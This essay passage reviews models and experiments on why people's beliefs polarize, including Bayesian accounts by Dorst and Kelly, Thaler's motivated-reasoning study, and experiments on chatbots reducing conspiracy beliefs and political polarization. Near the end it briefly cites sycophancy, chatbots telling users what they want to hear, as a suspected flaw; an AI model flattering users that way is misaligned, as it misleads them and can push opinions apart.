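Americans who doubt climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership carries little risk. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extend their model to communities that investigate several unrelated questions at once. In this version, scientists decide whom to trust by how much they agree across all of the questions. Two scientists who agree about the first question trust each other's data on the second, and so tend to agree about that too. The community divides into factions with matching sets of beliefs, although no scientist in the model has an ideology.

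Freeborn's model in *Rational Factionalization for Agents with Probabilistically Related Beliefs* produces factions without any mistrust. Everyone in the model sees the same evidence, gives it the same likelihood ratio, and agrees on how each belief bears on the others. They differ only in their priors. For example, someone's views on vaccines and on climate change may both depend on whether they think scientific institutions are reliable. News about a vaccine then also affects what people believe about scientists and the climate, by amounts that depend on their priors. Freeborn argues that people's beliefs must either converge overall or spread out and become correlated, and that they can't spread out in every direction at once.

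Freeborn's result depends on the evidence being incomplete. In the model, all of the evidence bears directly on a single belief, and people have to infer what it means for their other beliefs. If they received enough evidence to settle every question, the usual theorems would apply and their beliefs would converge. Incomplete evidence is a realistic assumption, since few people who read about a vaccine also investigate how scientific institutions work. The assumption that everyone agrees on how all the beliefs are connected is less realistic. The model also leaves out social trust and political alliances, as Freeborn acknowledges.

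Freeborn's explanation fits beliefs with an obvious link, such as those about vaccines and climate change, while Weatherall and O'Connor's is more useful when no sensible link is apparent, as with climate change and the dangers of legalizing marijuana. But people could also adopt both opinions from the same party, without weighing any evidence.

### Looking for common ground first

Benoît and Dubra advised bringing people closer on background matters before giving them more evidence. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) studies online arguments that bear on this advice. It begins with polls from before and after September 27, 2018, when Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh testified to the US Senate about her accusation of sexual assault. The share of Americans who were unsure whom to believe fell from 42% to 22%. Belief in Ford rose from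 32% to 45%, and belief in Kavanaugh from 26% to 33%. Afterward, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The shared testimony may have divided people, but so may several days of partisan commentary, and the polls can't separate the two effects.

The study uses discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a badge to replies that change it. Language models labeled the replies according to ten strategies, and the researchers estimated how each strategy was related to winning a badge. Positive numbers in the table mean a badge was more likely.

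| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and changing the subject | −0.48 |

Freeborn and colleagues interpret this in terms of common ground, the things both people in a conversation accept. A concession shows that they already share some beliefs, and may make the poster less suspicious of the other person's motives, so that both interpret later evidence the same way. An attack on the poster's reasoning may instead bring up the assumptions they disagree about.

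The study doesn't test this interpretation, because it didn't measure anyone's background beliefs. Concessions may be more common in conversations that are already going well, or in replies to posters with moderate views. The negative figure for logic and evidence is small, and the label may cover replies that only mention evidence as well as those that use it effectively. The forum is also an unusually favorable place for persuasion, since its moderators insist on good faith and people go there to have their opinions challenged.

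## Whether divergence shows faulty reasoning

Sound reasoners can end up further apart after seeing the same evidence, so divergence alone doesn't prove that anyone has reasoned badly. A better sign of faulty reasoning may be that people can often predict which way their beliefs will move, which standard Bayesian reasoning doesn't allow.

### The rule against predictable belief change

The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, illustrates the rule with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 expects heads with probability 0.6. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that it is fair to 0.417. If it lands tails, the probability rises to 0.625. Weighting each result by its chance gives

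$$0.6 \times 0.417 + 0.4 \times 0.625 = 0.5,$$

which is where the person began. The toss is certain to change their belief, but on average they can't expect it to go up or down. Anyone who expected to be more confident after learning more would already have a reason to be more confident now. This is the rule broken by the gambler who becomes surer of red after every spin. Philosophers call it Reflection, and mathematicians call it the martingale property.

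Alice, who became surer that the death penalty deters murder after reading one study on each side, obeys the rule too. Before she reads anything, her model of how experts influence research gives her these expectations:

| What the two studies find | Chance, in Alice's view | Her belief in deterrence afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Both for deterrence | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| One on each side | 0.40 | 0.88 |
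| Both against deterrence | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The weighted average is 0.80, Alice's starting point. An experimenter who has already picked one study for each side can predict that Alice will become more confident and Bob less. Alice can't predict this because she doesn't know the studies' results. If the experimenter told her that the results conflict, she would move to 0.88 before reading the studies. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) points out that the usual models of rational divergence explain how a better-informed outsider can foresee polarization, but that people in those models can't foresee their own.

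### Predictions people make about themselves

Yet people do foresee how their opinions will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on facts about the world, and most students at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but he could tell which one he would probably hold after a few years at either place. Choosing Oxford gave him no evidence about the distinction. Dorst also gives everyday examples, such as a person with an odd new pain who avoids searching for it online because an hour of searching would make it seem more worrying.

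Dorst also cites a study in which 30.3% of students became more liberal at college and 16.8% became more conservative. A moderate student entering a liberal university should therefore expect, on average, to move left. This example is less decisive than Cohen's, because a student who thinks that college makes people better informed can follow the rule by becoming slightly more liberal before arriving.

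To avoid replies like this, Dorst describes Nathan, who is about to start following politics. Nathan gives a probability of 0.5 each to the claims that abortion is wrong and that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between them, so he also gives 0.5 to the claim that they are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people who follow politics accept both or reject both. Suppose he sees at least a 40% chance of becoming a Republican who is at least 70% sure that both are true, and the same chance of becoming a Democrat who is at least 70% sure that both are false. In either case, he will be at least 70% sure that the claims are both true or both false. His expected future confidence in that is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, above his present 0.5.

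Nathan could reply that there may be a hidden connection. If Republicans are right about abortion, perhaps they are more likely to be right about guns, in which case his present confidence should already be above 0.5. Dorst tries to block this reply using covariance, a measure of how strongly two things go together. If A and G are the two claims and P* stands for Nathan's future beliefs, the rule implies that

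$$\text{Cov}_{\text{now}}(A,G) = \text{E}[\text{Cov}_{\text{future}}(A,G)] + \text{Cov}(P^*(A), P^*(G)).$$

The last term is positive, because Nathan expects his future opinions on the two claims to rise or fall together. The rule can then hold only if he expects the covariance between the claims themselves to fall. Dorst thinks it would be bizarre for Nathan to expect this. But covariance also falls when a person becomes surer, and it is zero for someone certain whether each claim is true, however closely the claims are connected. So the argument works if Nathan begins by seeing no connection between the claims, but not if he begins by suspecting one.

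### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Cohen would have met different people and read different books at Harvard than at Oxford, so his evidence would have differed too. A closer parallel to people who share evidence is a supporter of the death penalty who is about to read two conflicting studies and knows from experience that they will find more wrong with the one they dislike. Thomas Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that such a reader can end up with a stronger belief and be justified in holding it.

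Kelly doesn't defend dogmatism. A dogmatist who believes that the death penalty deters murder concludes that any evidence to the contrary must be misleading, and so ignores it. If two equally reliable authorities disagreed, a dogmatist would side with whichever spoke first, and it is hard to believe that the order could matter so much.

But people in the experiments spend longer on unwelcome evidence, as Edwards and Smith found, rather than ignoring it. Kelly compares two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato who doubts that human souls are immortal and hears Socrates argue that they are. One Cebes rejects the argument because he thinks its conclusion is false. The other is suspicious enough to study it closely, and discovers that it uses a word in two senses. His disbelief explains why he found the flaw, but he rejects the argument because of the flaw, which would be just as good a reason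 for someone who longed to be immortal.

The same can happen with data. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbor, a supporter credits the death penalty and looks no further. An opponent looks for another cause, and if they find a plausible one, they are right to treat the figures as weaker evidence. Kelly concludes that the two people have the same data but not the same evidence in a broader sense, which includes the rival explanations each knows about. Scientists also put more effort into explaining results that don't fit the accepted theory than results that do.

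Whether such a reader breaks the rule against predictable belief change depends on how they use what they find. Suppose half of all studies have a hidden flaw that makes them equally likely to report either answer, while the other half get the right answer 80% of the time. Close reading always reveals the flaw. A supporter skims two conflicting studies, then closely reads only the one against deterrence.

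| | Chance | Supporter's belief in deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| After skimming both | | 0.80 |
| Close reading finds a flaw | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Close reading finds no flaw | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The supporter will probably find a flaw and gain confidence, but a smaller chance of a larger drop offsets this, so their confidence stays at 0.80 on average. The supporter and an opponent can still move apart without either making a mistake. If both studies are flawed, the supporter's confidence will rise to 0.88, while that of an opponent who closely reads only the other study will drop from 0.20 to 0.12.

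To follow the rule, though, the supporter must lose confidence whenever the search finds no flaw, and remember that the study they only skimmed may be flawed too. A supporter who finds a flaw in the unwelcome study and takes the welcome one at face value will reach 0.94 instead of 0.88. Kelly similarly argues that people who know they examine unwelcome evidence more closely should be less confident in beliefs that may have benefited from this, particularly ones they picked up early in life. Kelly is more lenient with people who don't know about the tendency, comparing them to someone who has heard only bad things about an acquaintance and doesn't know that their informant leaves out the good.

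The philosopher Emily McWilliams thinks this is too lenient. According to Westfall's *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, she argues that a person's evidence includes any flaw they could grasp just by thinking harder about what they already have, but missed only because they had no motive to look. A flaw in the welcome study therefore counts against it even if the supporter hasn't noticed it. Otherwise, people could repeat the process and become very confident "based on shallow consideration of bad evidence."

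Westfall replies that by this standard, anyone who overlooked a flaw, however subtle, would be unjustified. People have limited time, and it makes sense to spend it where a mistake seems likely. Someone with a kind friend needn't investigate each kind act, but has good reason to look twice at a report that the friend was cruel. Westfall accepts that some minimum of scrutiny is required, and borrows two examples from the philosopher Errol Lord to suggest where it lies. In one, a man reading a magazine fails to take in what his wife is telling him. In the other, he doesn't know what is written on a slip of paper inside a book on his shelf. Both pieces of information were available to him, but he was in a position to know only the first.

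The students in the 1979 death penalty experiment seem closer to the man with the magazine. The researchers gave them written criticisms of both studies they read, so they hardly had to search for weaknesses in the study they liked. Kelly's defense applies better to people who read research on their own than to the students it was meant to explain.

### When it isn't clear what the evidence means

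The example with hidden flaws assumes that close reading finds every flaw. A real reader who finds no flaws in a study may have missed one, and may reasonably be unsure how much confidence to lose. Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure what one should conclude from it, and argues that such evidence can make predictable polarization rational.

The main example is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows Haley a string of letters with some blanks. If the coin landed heads, the blanks can be filled in to make an English word, as P?A?ET can become "planet". If it landed tails, no word fits. Haley looks at the string for seven seconds, then says how confident she is that the coin landed heads. Suppose she finds the word half the time when there is one.

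| | Chance | Confidence in heads, standard Bayesian view | Confidence in heads, Dorst's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word exists | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A word exists, but Haley misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Haley finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| *Average* | | *0.50* | *0.58* |

On the standard view, Haley learns only that her search failed, so her confidence that there is a word should drop to 1/3 whether or not there is one. Dorst thinks she can also respond to hints, such as whether the letters look like part of a word, without being sure she is reading them correctly. If she has missed a word, the hints make it rational for her confidence to be 2/3. She can't be certain that 2/3 is rational, because for all she knows there is no word and her confidence should be 1/3.

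In every row, the confidence in the last column is at least as close to the truth as the confidence in the standard column. So Haley has good reason to do the search, even though she can expect it to raise her confidence in heads from 0.50 to 0.58 on average. Thomas, who gets a solvable puzzle only if the coin lands tails, can expect his confidence in heads to fall. Dorst proves that this requires ambiguity. If people could always be sure what it was rational for them to believe, any update they expected to improve their decisions would obey the rule.

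In an experiment, Dorst put people in Haley's or Thomas's position for four coin tosses. Afterward, average confidence in heads was 57.7% for those in Haley's position and 36.3% for those in Thomas's. To test whether people were just underreacting to weak evidence, Dorst showed other participants marbles drawn from urns. The draws were sometimes weak evidence, but their meaning was always clear. These participants also moved apart, but much less. The experiment shows that puzzles like this push people in a predictable direction. It is harder to tell from the averages whether people who found no word were responding to real hints or just failing to lower their confidence enough.

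Haley and Thomas see different puzzles, but Dorst extends the idea to people who read the same studies, because looking for a flaw is much like looking for a word. A reader who finds one has a clear answer, while a reader who finds none remains unsure. Westfall doubts that the model fits, because a discovered flaw is clear evidence against a study, while an unsuccessful search is only ambiguous evidence for it. But that asymmetry seems to support Dorst's argument, as long as readers mostly look for flaws in the studies they dislike.

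A shift from 0.50 to 0.58 is modest, and Cohen could foresee a larger one. Dorst therefore imagines Haley doing a long series of puzzles with independent coins. Her average confidence in heads rises to about 58%, so she becomes nearly certain that more than half of the coins landed heads, which she thought only 50% likely at the start. Because she can foresee this change, she can't trust the opinion she will hold at the end. If she did trust it, and was 90% sure that she would end up 90% sure of something, she should already be at least 81% sure of it. In Dorst's solution, she forgets each string of letters after using it. She can then trust each next step on the questions she cares about, while still expecting the series as a whole to mislead her.

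The online essay *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* argues that the rule is worth keeping. It places the ambiguity in Haley's prior. She can ask how often a string *feels* like a word to her when there is one and when there isn't. The feeling is then ordinary evidence, and after she updates by Bayes' rule, her credence averages exactly 0.50. People can't keep track of so many possibilities, so their beliefs may well drift in practice, but the essay treats this drift as a sign that their reasoning has fallen short.

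The figures in the table lend this objection some support. When Haley finds no word, one exists only a third of the time, yet her confidence averages 44% (last column). She would be more accurate on average if she lowered her confidence by 11 points whenever she found no word. Dorst assumes that she has no better update available, which is plausible for someone who has never thought about the problem, but less so for someone who has seen the table.

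One reader's comment on *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* restates the objection as a bet. With Haley's figures, a gambler would pay her 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands heads, and 42 cents now for a ticket on tails that she hands over after the search, which is what she expects to value it at by then. The gambler would spend 92 cents and be sure to win a dollar. Haley can refuse the deal because a ticket on tails is worth 50 cents to her today, whenever she has to deliver it, so she isn't open to a guaranteed loss. Another reader replies by asking why she would insist on 50 cents for something she expects to value at less a moment later. She would have to say that she expects her later self to undervalue the ticket, but knowing that would give her a reason to correct for it.

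### Telling motives from expectations

Unlike Haley, who doesn't care how the coin lands, a partisan may care a great deal about the answer to a political question. Drift that comes from wanting a particular answer is harder to excuse, but most experiments can't separate the effects of wanting an answer from those of expecting it.

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticize the two most common experimental designs, which vary either a study's conclusion or the party behind a message. They argue that both designs change not only people's political motivation but also other things that affect their reasoning.

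It is hard to separate whether people like a study's conclusion from whether they expected it. Most Democrats would both welcome and expect a study finding that gun control reduces crime. A Democrat who rates it highly may be defending the party's position, or may sensibly think that a study with an expected result is less likely to be a bad one. Randomly assigning the study's conclusion doesn't solve the problem, because researchers can't randomly assign the beliefs that come with belonging to a party. The notes to a podcast episode with Tappin, *How does your identity influence what you believe*, raise the possibility that apparent effects of group identity come from "plain old boring prior beliefs."

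The 51 experiments that Ditto and his coauthors combined used designs like these, so their average bias of about half a standard deviation reflects both motive and expectation in unknown proportions. In Stagnaro's numeracy experiment, adjusting for people's beliefs about each policy reduced the partisan gap only slightly. This suggests that expectation doesn't fully explain the gap, though a survey question about a policy is a crude measure of what someone expects to see in a table of data.

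In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) avoids the problem by giving people messages from which an unbiased reasoner would learn nothing. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on nine political topics, including crime, refugees and racial discrimination. For each question, they gave the median of their beliefs, a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying the true answer was above or below that number. The message came at random from True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, and they judged how likely it was to have come from True News.

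Suppose Gwen, a Democrat, answers a question about hiring, where a higher number means more discrimination. She then reads that the truth is above her guess. True News sends this message if the truth is above her guess, and Fake News sends it if the truth is below. She has just said that these are equally likely, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.5 = 1 and gives her no information about the source. The same is true of a message saying "below". Her prior therefore can't explain why she would trust one message more than the other, because by design every message compares the truth with the midpoint of that prior.

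People still rated a message that favored their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than one that favored the other party (standard error 0.6 points). The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans, and Thaler found it again a year later with new participants. People trusted messages on three politically neutral topics less than those that favored their party but more than those that favored the other party. People also trusted Fake News that reinforced their mistakes more than True News that would have corrected them. Thaler checked whether people had misreported their medians or misunderstood how Fake News worked, and concluded that neither was likely to explain the results.

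This violates the rule against predictable belief change. If Gwen starts out thinking the two sources are equally likely, a gap of 9 points means she gives "above" a 54.5% chance of being true and "below" a 45.5% chance. A 45.5% chance that "below" is true leaves a 54.5% chance that the truth is above her guess, which is the same chance she gives it after "above". Her belief therefore moves toward her party's side whichever message she gets. People did change their answers in a similar way, moving away from the population's average more often than toward it, although the messages gave them no information.

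The effect is small, which may be why it was hard to detect in earlier studies. Thaler notes that experiments using informative messages have produced conflicting results on whether people respond more to good news than to bad, partly because people tend to respond too little to news of any kind.

A different approach is to give people evidence that should drive them apart and compare their responses with the Bayesian answer. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), repeated Jern and colleagues' diagnosis experiment with 314 people. People moved apart less than sound reasoning required. When the test results should have made them surer of their first opinion, 44.8% became surer, compared with 30.5% of a control group whose test results canceled out, but the average change in certainty was almost the same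 in both groups. When the results should have made people less sure, their certainty fell substantially.

Gelpí and colleagues compared the answers with computer models limited to 2, 10 or 100 possibilities at a time, and the models with two fitted best. The divergence in this task depends on weighing four diseases against one another, so people who can keep only a couple in mind often won't diverge. Limited attention therefore reduced polarization here, although it is usually blamed for causing it.

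In a second experiment, 1,206 people investigated problems such as acid in a lake in their home state. For half of them, one of the two possible explanations would mean a 5% rise in their taxes. The prospect of higher taxes had no detectable effect on how they responded to the evidence, and models with motivated reasoning fitted worse than the model without it. But liberals and moderates were more inclined from the start to blame human activity for the acid, whichever explanation the background information favored. The experiment is a weak test of political loyalty, however, because an imaginary tax bill is very different from a conviction that someone shares with friends and family.

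### How much each account can explain

Thaler's result allows a rough estimate of how far motive alone could push people apart. Raising someone's trust in a message from 50% to 54.5% is like giving them extra evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If motive had the same effect on how people read ordinary studies with a likelihood ratio of 4, a single study would multiply a sympathetic reader's odds by 4.8 and a hostile reader's by 3.3. Both would move in the direction of the evidence, as people do in Guess and Coppock's experiments. After one study on each side, the evidence would cancel out, leaving only the effect of motive. A supporter's probability would rise from 0.80 to 0.85, and an opponent's would fall from 0.20 to 0.15.

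Bias has a real effect that differences in priors don't explain, but the effect is probably small for each piece of evidence. Bias doesn't explain all of the biased grading in the older experiments, because some of that is reasonable suspicion of surprising results. The best evidence for the rational account comes from experiments where researchers supplied the background assumptions, and even there many people failed to diverge when they should have. Its explanations for the death penalty and other real disputes could be true, but nobody has measured how much of the divergence they cover. Uneven scrutiny probably accounts for some of it too. Whether that is a fault depends largely on whether people allow for the flaws they didn't look for, which these experiments didn't measure.

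Neither account explains much of the larger drift in opinion that people can foresee when they choose a college or a city. Those who choose differently hear different arguments from different people, and most of their divergence comes from evidence they don't share.

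## The case that AI advisors will bring users together

If people drift apart largely because they hear different things from different people, an advisor that tells everyone much the same thing might bring them closer. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, expects AI chatbots to have this effect. Matthews compares them with older technologies. The printing press made people's views of reality diverge, partly by spreading Protestant ideas and partly by letting scholars compare texts and notice contradictions. American television news brought people's views closer together. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinnertime were showing one of three similar newscasts.

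Matthews thinks social media divides people as the printing press did, because it shows each user different material. A chatbot is more like network news, since it behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context. After an immigration agent shot and killed a driver named Renee Good in Minneapolis, people on Elon Musk's social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company, whether Good had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she hadn't, which annoyed many conservatives in the discussion. Matthews found that rival chatbots gave similar answers, which isn't surprising, because their makers train them on very similar text.

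In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls chatbots a "technocratising force" because they return influence to experts. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams also says that companies don't design chatbots to maximize engagement, and that a chatbot can respond to each person's own doubts. Hvylya also reports that chatbots are patient with skeptics and don't talk down to them, so people can concede a point to one without losing status.

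A conversation with a chatbot also has no audience. On Kahan's theory, people defend their group's view of the facts because friends and colleagues would think less of them for abandoning it. Someone who changes their mind in private can at least delay that disapproval. Williams describes the overall argument as highly speculative.

Even if people converge, as the optimists predict, they may not converge on the truth. Matthews points out that the consensus on network news was narrow and slanted. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. In *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*, Banjo (2026) complains that chatbots now spread a stale center-left conventional wisdom.

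### Burn-Murdoch's simulated users

The argument reached a wider audience on March 28, 2026, when John Burn-Murdoch published an article in the *Financial Times* headlined "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reports that Burn-Murdoch suggests chatbots belong with radio and television, which favored elites and experts because so few people could broadcast. His article uses data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

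Burn-Murdoch's analysis measured chatbots' answers, not changes in people's beliefs. James Rosen-Birch describes the method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch used language models as simulated users and instructed half of them to hold opinions based on the survey. The simulated users then discussed politics with the leading chatbots. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the user's starting opinion and 20% on the chatbot's answer.

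This formula makes convergence very likely. Suppose two users start at 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale and the chatbot answers 5 to both. They end at 2.6 and 7.4, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 4.8. If the chatbot leans toward each user, answering 3 to the first and 7 to the second, the gap still shrinks, to 5.6. The gap can grow only if the chatbot's answers are further apart than the users' opinions. The analysis is therefore some evidence that chatbots give more moderate answers than many voters would, but the claim that people will move toward those answers is an assumption.

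Rosen-Birch argues that the assumption has little support. Burn-Murdoch cited a study in *Science* to justify it, but the chatbots in that study had instructions to persuade people, and its results don't imply that every user will move 20% of the way. Rosen-Birch also objects that simulated users are an unproven substitute for people, and that the analysis ignores sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, objects that Burn-Murdoch's article offers no evidence that social media is populist.

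### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiments with real people did find a shift of about a fifth, though the chatbot was trying to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI model condensed each belief into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against the theory and addressed each person's reasons for believing it. A control group talked with the model about something else.

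The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, even among people whose beliefs were deeply entrenched. In the first of the two experiments, the effect was still present when the researchers contacted people again two months later. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published a correction that lowered the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, but the headline results stayed the same. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the finding to beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice.

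Optimists could explain this success in several ways. People may trust a chatbot because it seems neutral, lower their guard because it is polite and patient, or find its evidence convincing. Later experiments tried to separate these explanations. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the conversations still worked when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which some people knew they were talking to an AI and others thought it was a person. The chatbot worked despite people's awareness that it was an AI.

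In the most thorough test, *Just the Facts* (November 2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran two experiments with a total of 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Did the effect shrink substantially? |
|---|---|
| They told people that the AI would try to change their minds | No |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | No |
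| They told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | No |
| They made the AI's replies about half as long | No |
| They replaced the conversation with one message tailored to the person | No |
| They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | Yes |

The second experiment included a control group that talked with the AI about pets, firefighters or medical care. The researchers had kept only people who rated their belief at 50 or higher, so without a control group, regression to the mean could explain part of the drop.

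These results suggest that the evidence accounts for most of the persuasion. They count against the idea that people cling to conspiracy theories whatever the facts, and they fit Coppock's claim that people usually move toward the evidence they see. They also weaken part of the optimists' argument, because an openly adversarial chatbot and one that sent only a single message both still persuaded people. But tone and framing may still make some difference. Most of the altered versions in the first experiment had only about 130 participants each, enough to detect a halving of the effect but not a much smaller reduction. Every conversation was also private, so the experiments can't show whether having no audience helps.

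Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be as persuasive as the AI if they had the same evidence, but people rarely have it. Participants chose which theory to discuss, and no human expert knows the relevant facts about every theory that a couple of thousand people might choose.

The researchers studied only believers, but we can estimate how the same evidence would change the gap between believers and everyone else. A 20% reduction takes a believer from 0.80 to 0.64, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.44. A doubter at 0.10 who gave the evidence the same weight would drop to 0.05. The gap would shrink from 0.70 to 0.59, even though both people moved in the same direction and stayed equally far apart in log-odds. Because the doubter started close to zero, the believer accounts for about three-quarters of the total movement.

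### Chatbots that argue with both sides

Political opinions are usually harder to check than conspiracy theories, and both sides may have good arguments. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether a chatbot could still make people's views less extreme. In two experiments, 1,035 Americans rated their views on aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy, using 11-point scales from very liberal to very conservative. Each person then explained their most extreme answer.

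GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, argued against that view. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's points and asked questions. People had to send at least six messages before they could continue. A control group chatted about firefighters.

Hruschka and Appel measured polarization as a person's distance from the middle of the scale, up to a maximum of 5. The average fell from about 4.1 before the conversations to about 3.5 afterward. But that average includes the control group, and some of the fall is probably regression to the mean, since the researchers had picked each person's most extreme answer. Compared with the control group, both versions of the chatbot reduced extremity by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.3 points. The first experiment alone found no significant differences between the groups.

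The chatbot's manner had no detectable effect on people's positions, but it did affect how they felt about their opponents. People who talked to the more receptive version felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them than the control group did, by 0.23 standard deviations on one measure and 0.31 on another. On the first measure, they were 0.55 standard deviations warmer than people who talked to the blunt version. So the blunt chatbot moderated people's opinions but probably made them colder toward the other side. Hruschka and Appel took all these measurements immediately after the conversation.

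The effect on opinions can last longer. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports an experiment with 811 Americans in which a chatbot persuaded people to take more moderate positions on US support for Ukraine. Polarization fell by about 20 percentage points, and the effect was still there a month later. In a second experiment, on immigration, with 838 people, Walter compared the chatbot with a fixed text and with human persuaders who were paid for succeeding. All three reduced polarization by roughly 10 points, so, as in the conspiracy experiments, people didn't need a conversation to change their minds.

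In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, people with opposing views received different evidence. Liberals heard the case for a more conservative policy, and conservatives heard the case for a more liberal one. If people usually move a little toward whatever arguments they hear, this should bring them closer together. But it requires giving each person the arguments they are least likely to ask for, and an ordinary advisor doesn't do that unless its designers or users tell it to.

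### Open conversations about policy

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, studied a situation closer to ordinary chatbot use. They wanted to judge whether a chatbot's influence on political opinions is healthy without deciding which opinions are correct. Their standard was the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of citizens before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion. They argue that if chatbots shift opinions in the same directions as these discussions do, that is some reason to think the chatbots' influence is benign.

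They took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes, government benefits, climate and energy, voting rules and the behavior of chatbots. One proposal was to give every adult $1,000 a month. They asked 4,088 Americans to each rate the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, before and after a conversation with one of six AI models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked about travel.

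The researchers told these models only to keep their name and maker secret, whereas the chatbots in the other experiments had instructions to argue for a position. The researchers encouraged participants to use the conversation to explore their own views, and supplied an editable opening message asking the model to be a discussion partner. The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average.

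About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction in the conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. This correlation was statistically significant for the questions about American politics and for those about chatbots, but there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models' effects on people's opinions were similar, with no significant differences overall, which supports the optimists' view that rival companies' chatbots push people in much the same direction.

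But the conversations did not bring people closer together, as the deliberative polls had.

| Average change, on a scale from 0 to 10 | AI conversations | Deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | +0.11 on American politics, +0.10 on chatbots | −0.13 |
| Partisan gap | +0.03 | −0.31 |

The increase in spread is small. A standard deviation of 3, for example, would have risen to 3.1. The increase was statistically significant when Hewitt and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the conversations. But answers may spread out a little when people just think about a question and answer it again, and the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07). If discussing a policy had no effect on spread, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance about 7% of the time. So the experiment provides only weak evidence that the conversations pushed people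 apart, and somewhat better evidence that they didn't pull them together.

The change in the partisan gap was too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.71). So if the spread did increase, most of the increase was probably within each party or among people in neither, not between Democrats and Republicans. The comparison with the deliberative polls also needs some caution, because Hewitt and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a chatbot or a poll. The polls were held in earlier years, with different people and a much more demanding exercise.

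### Why correction and conversation can have different effects

Conversations could shift average opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll and still leave people further apart. Suppose Rosa and Sam each discuss with the chatbot the proposal to give every adult $1,000 a month. Rosa's support starts at 6 out of 10 and Sam's at 4. Rosa worries about poverty, asks what the money would do for poor families, and ends at 8. Sam worries about the cost, asks how the government would pay for it, and ends at 3. The average rises from 5 to 5.5, and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2.5.

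The chatbot may have answered both of them accurately, and both may have weighed the answers sensibly. They moved apart because they asked different questions and so received different evidence. In a deliberative poll, Rosa would have had to hear about the cost and Sam about the families. If they belonged to the same party, their conversations would add to the spread of opinion without directly widening the partisan gap.

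This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear. Their analysis doesn't confirm this either. A third possibility is that people who had never thought about a proposal started near the middle of the scale and then formed an opinion, which Kuhn and Lao would not count as genuine polarization.

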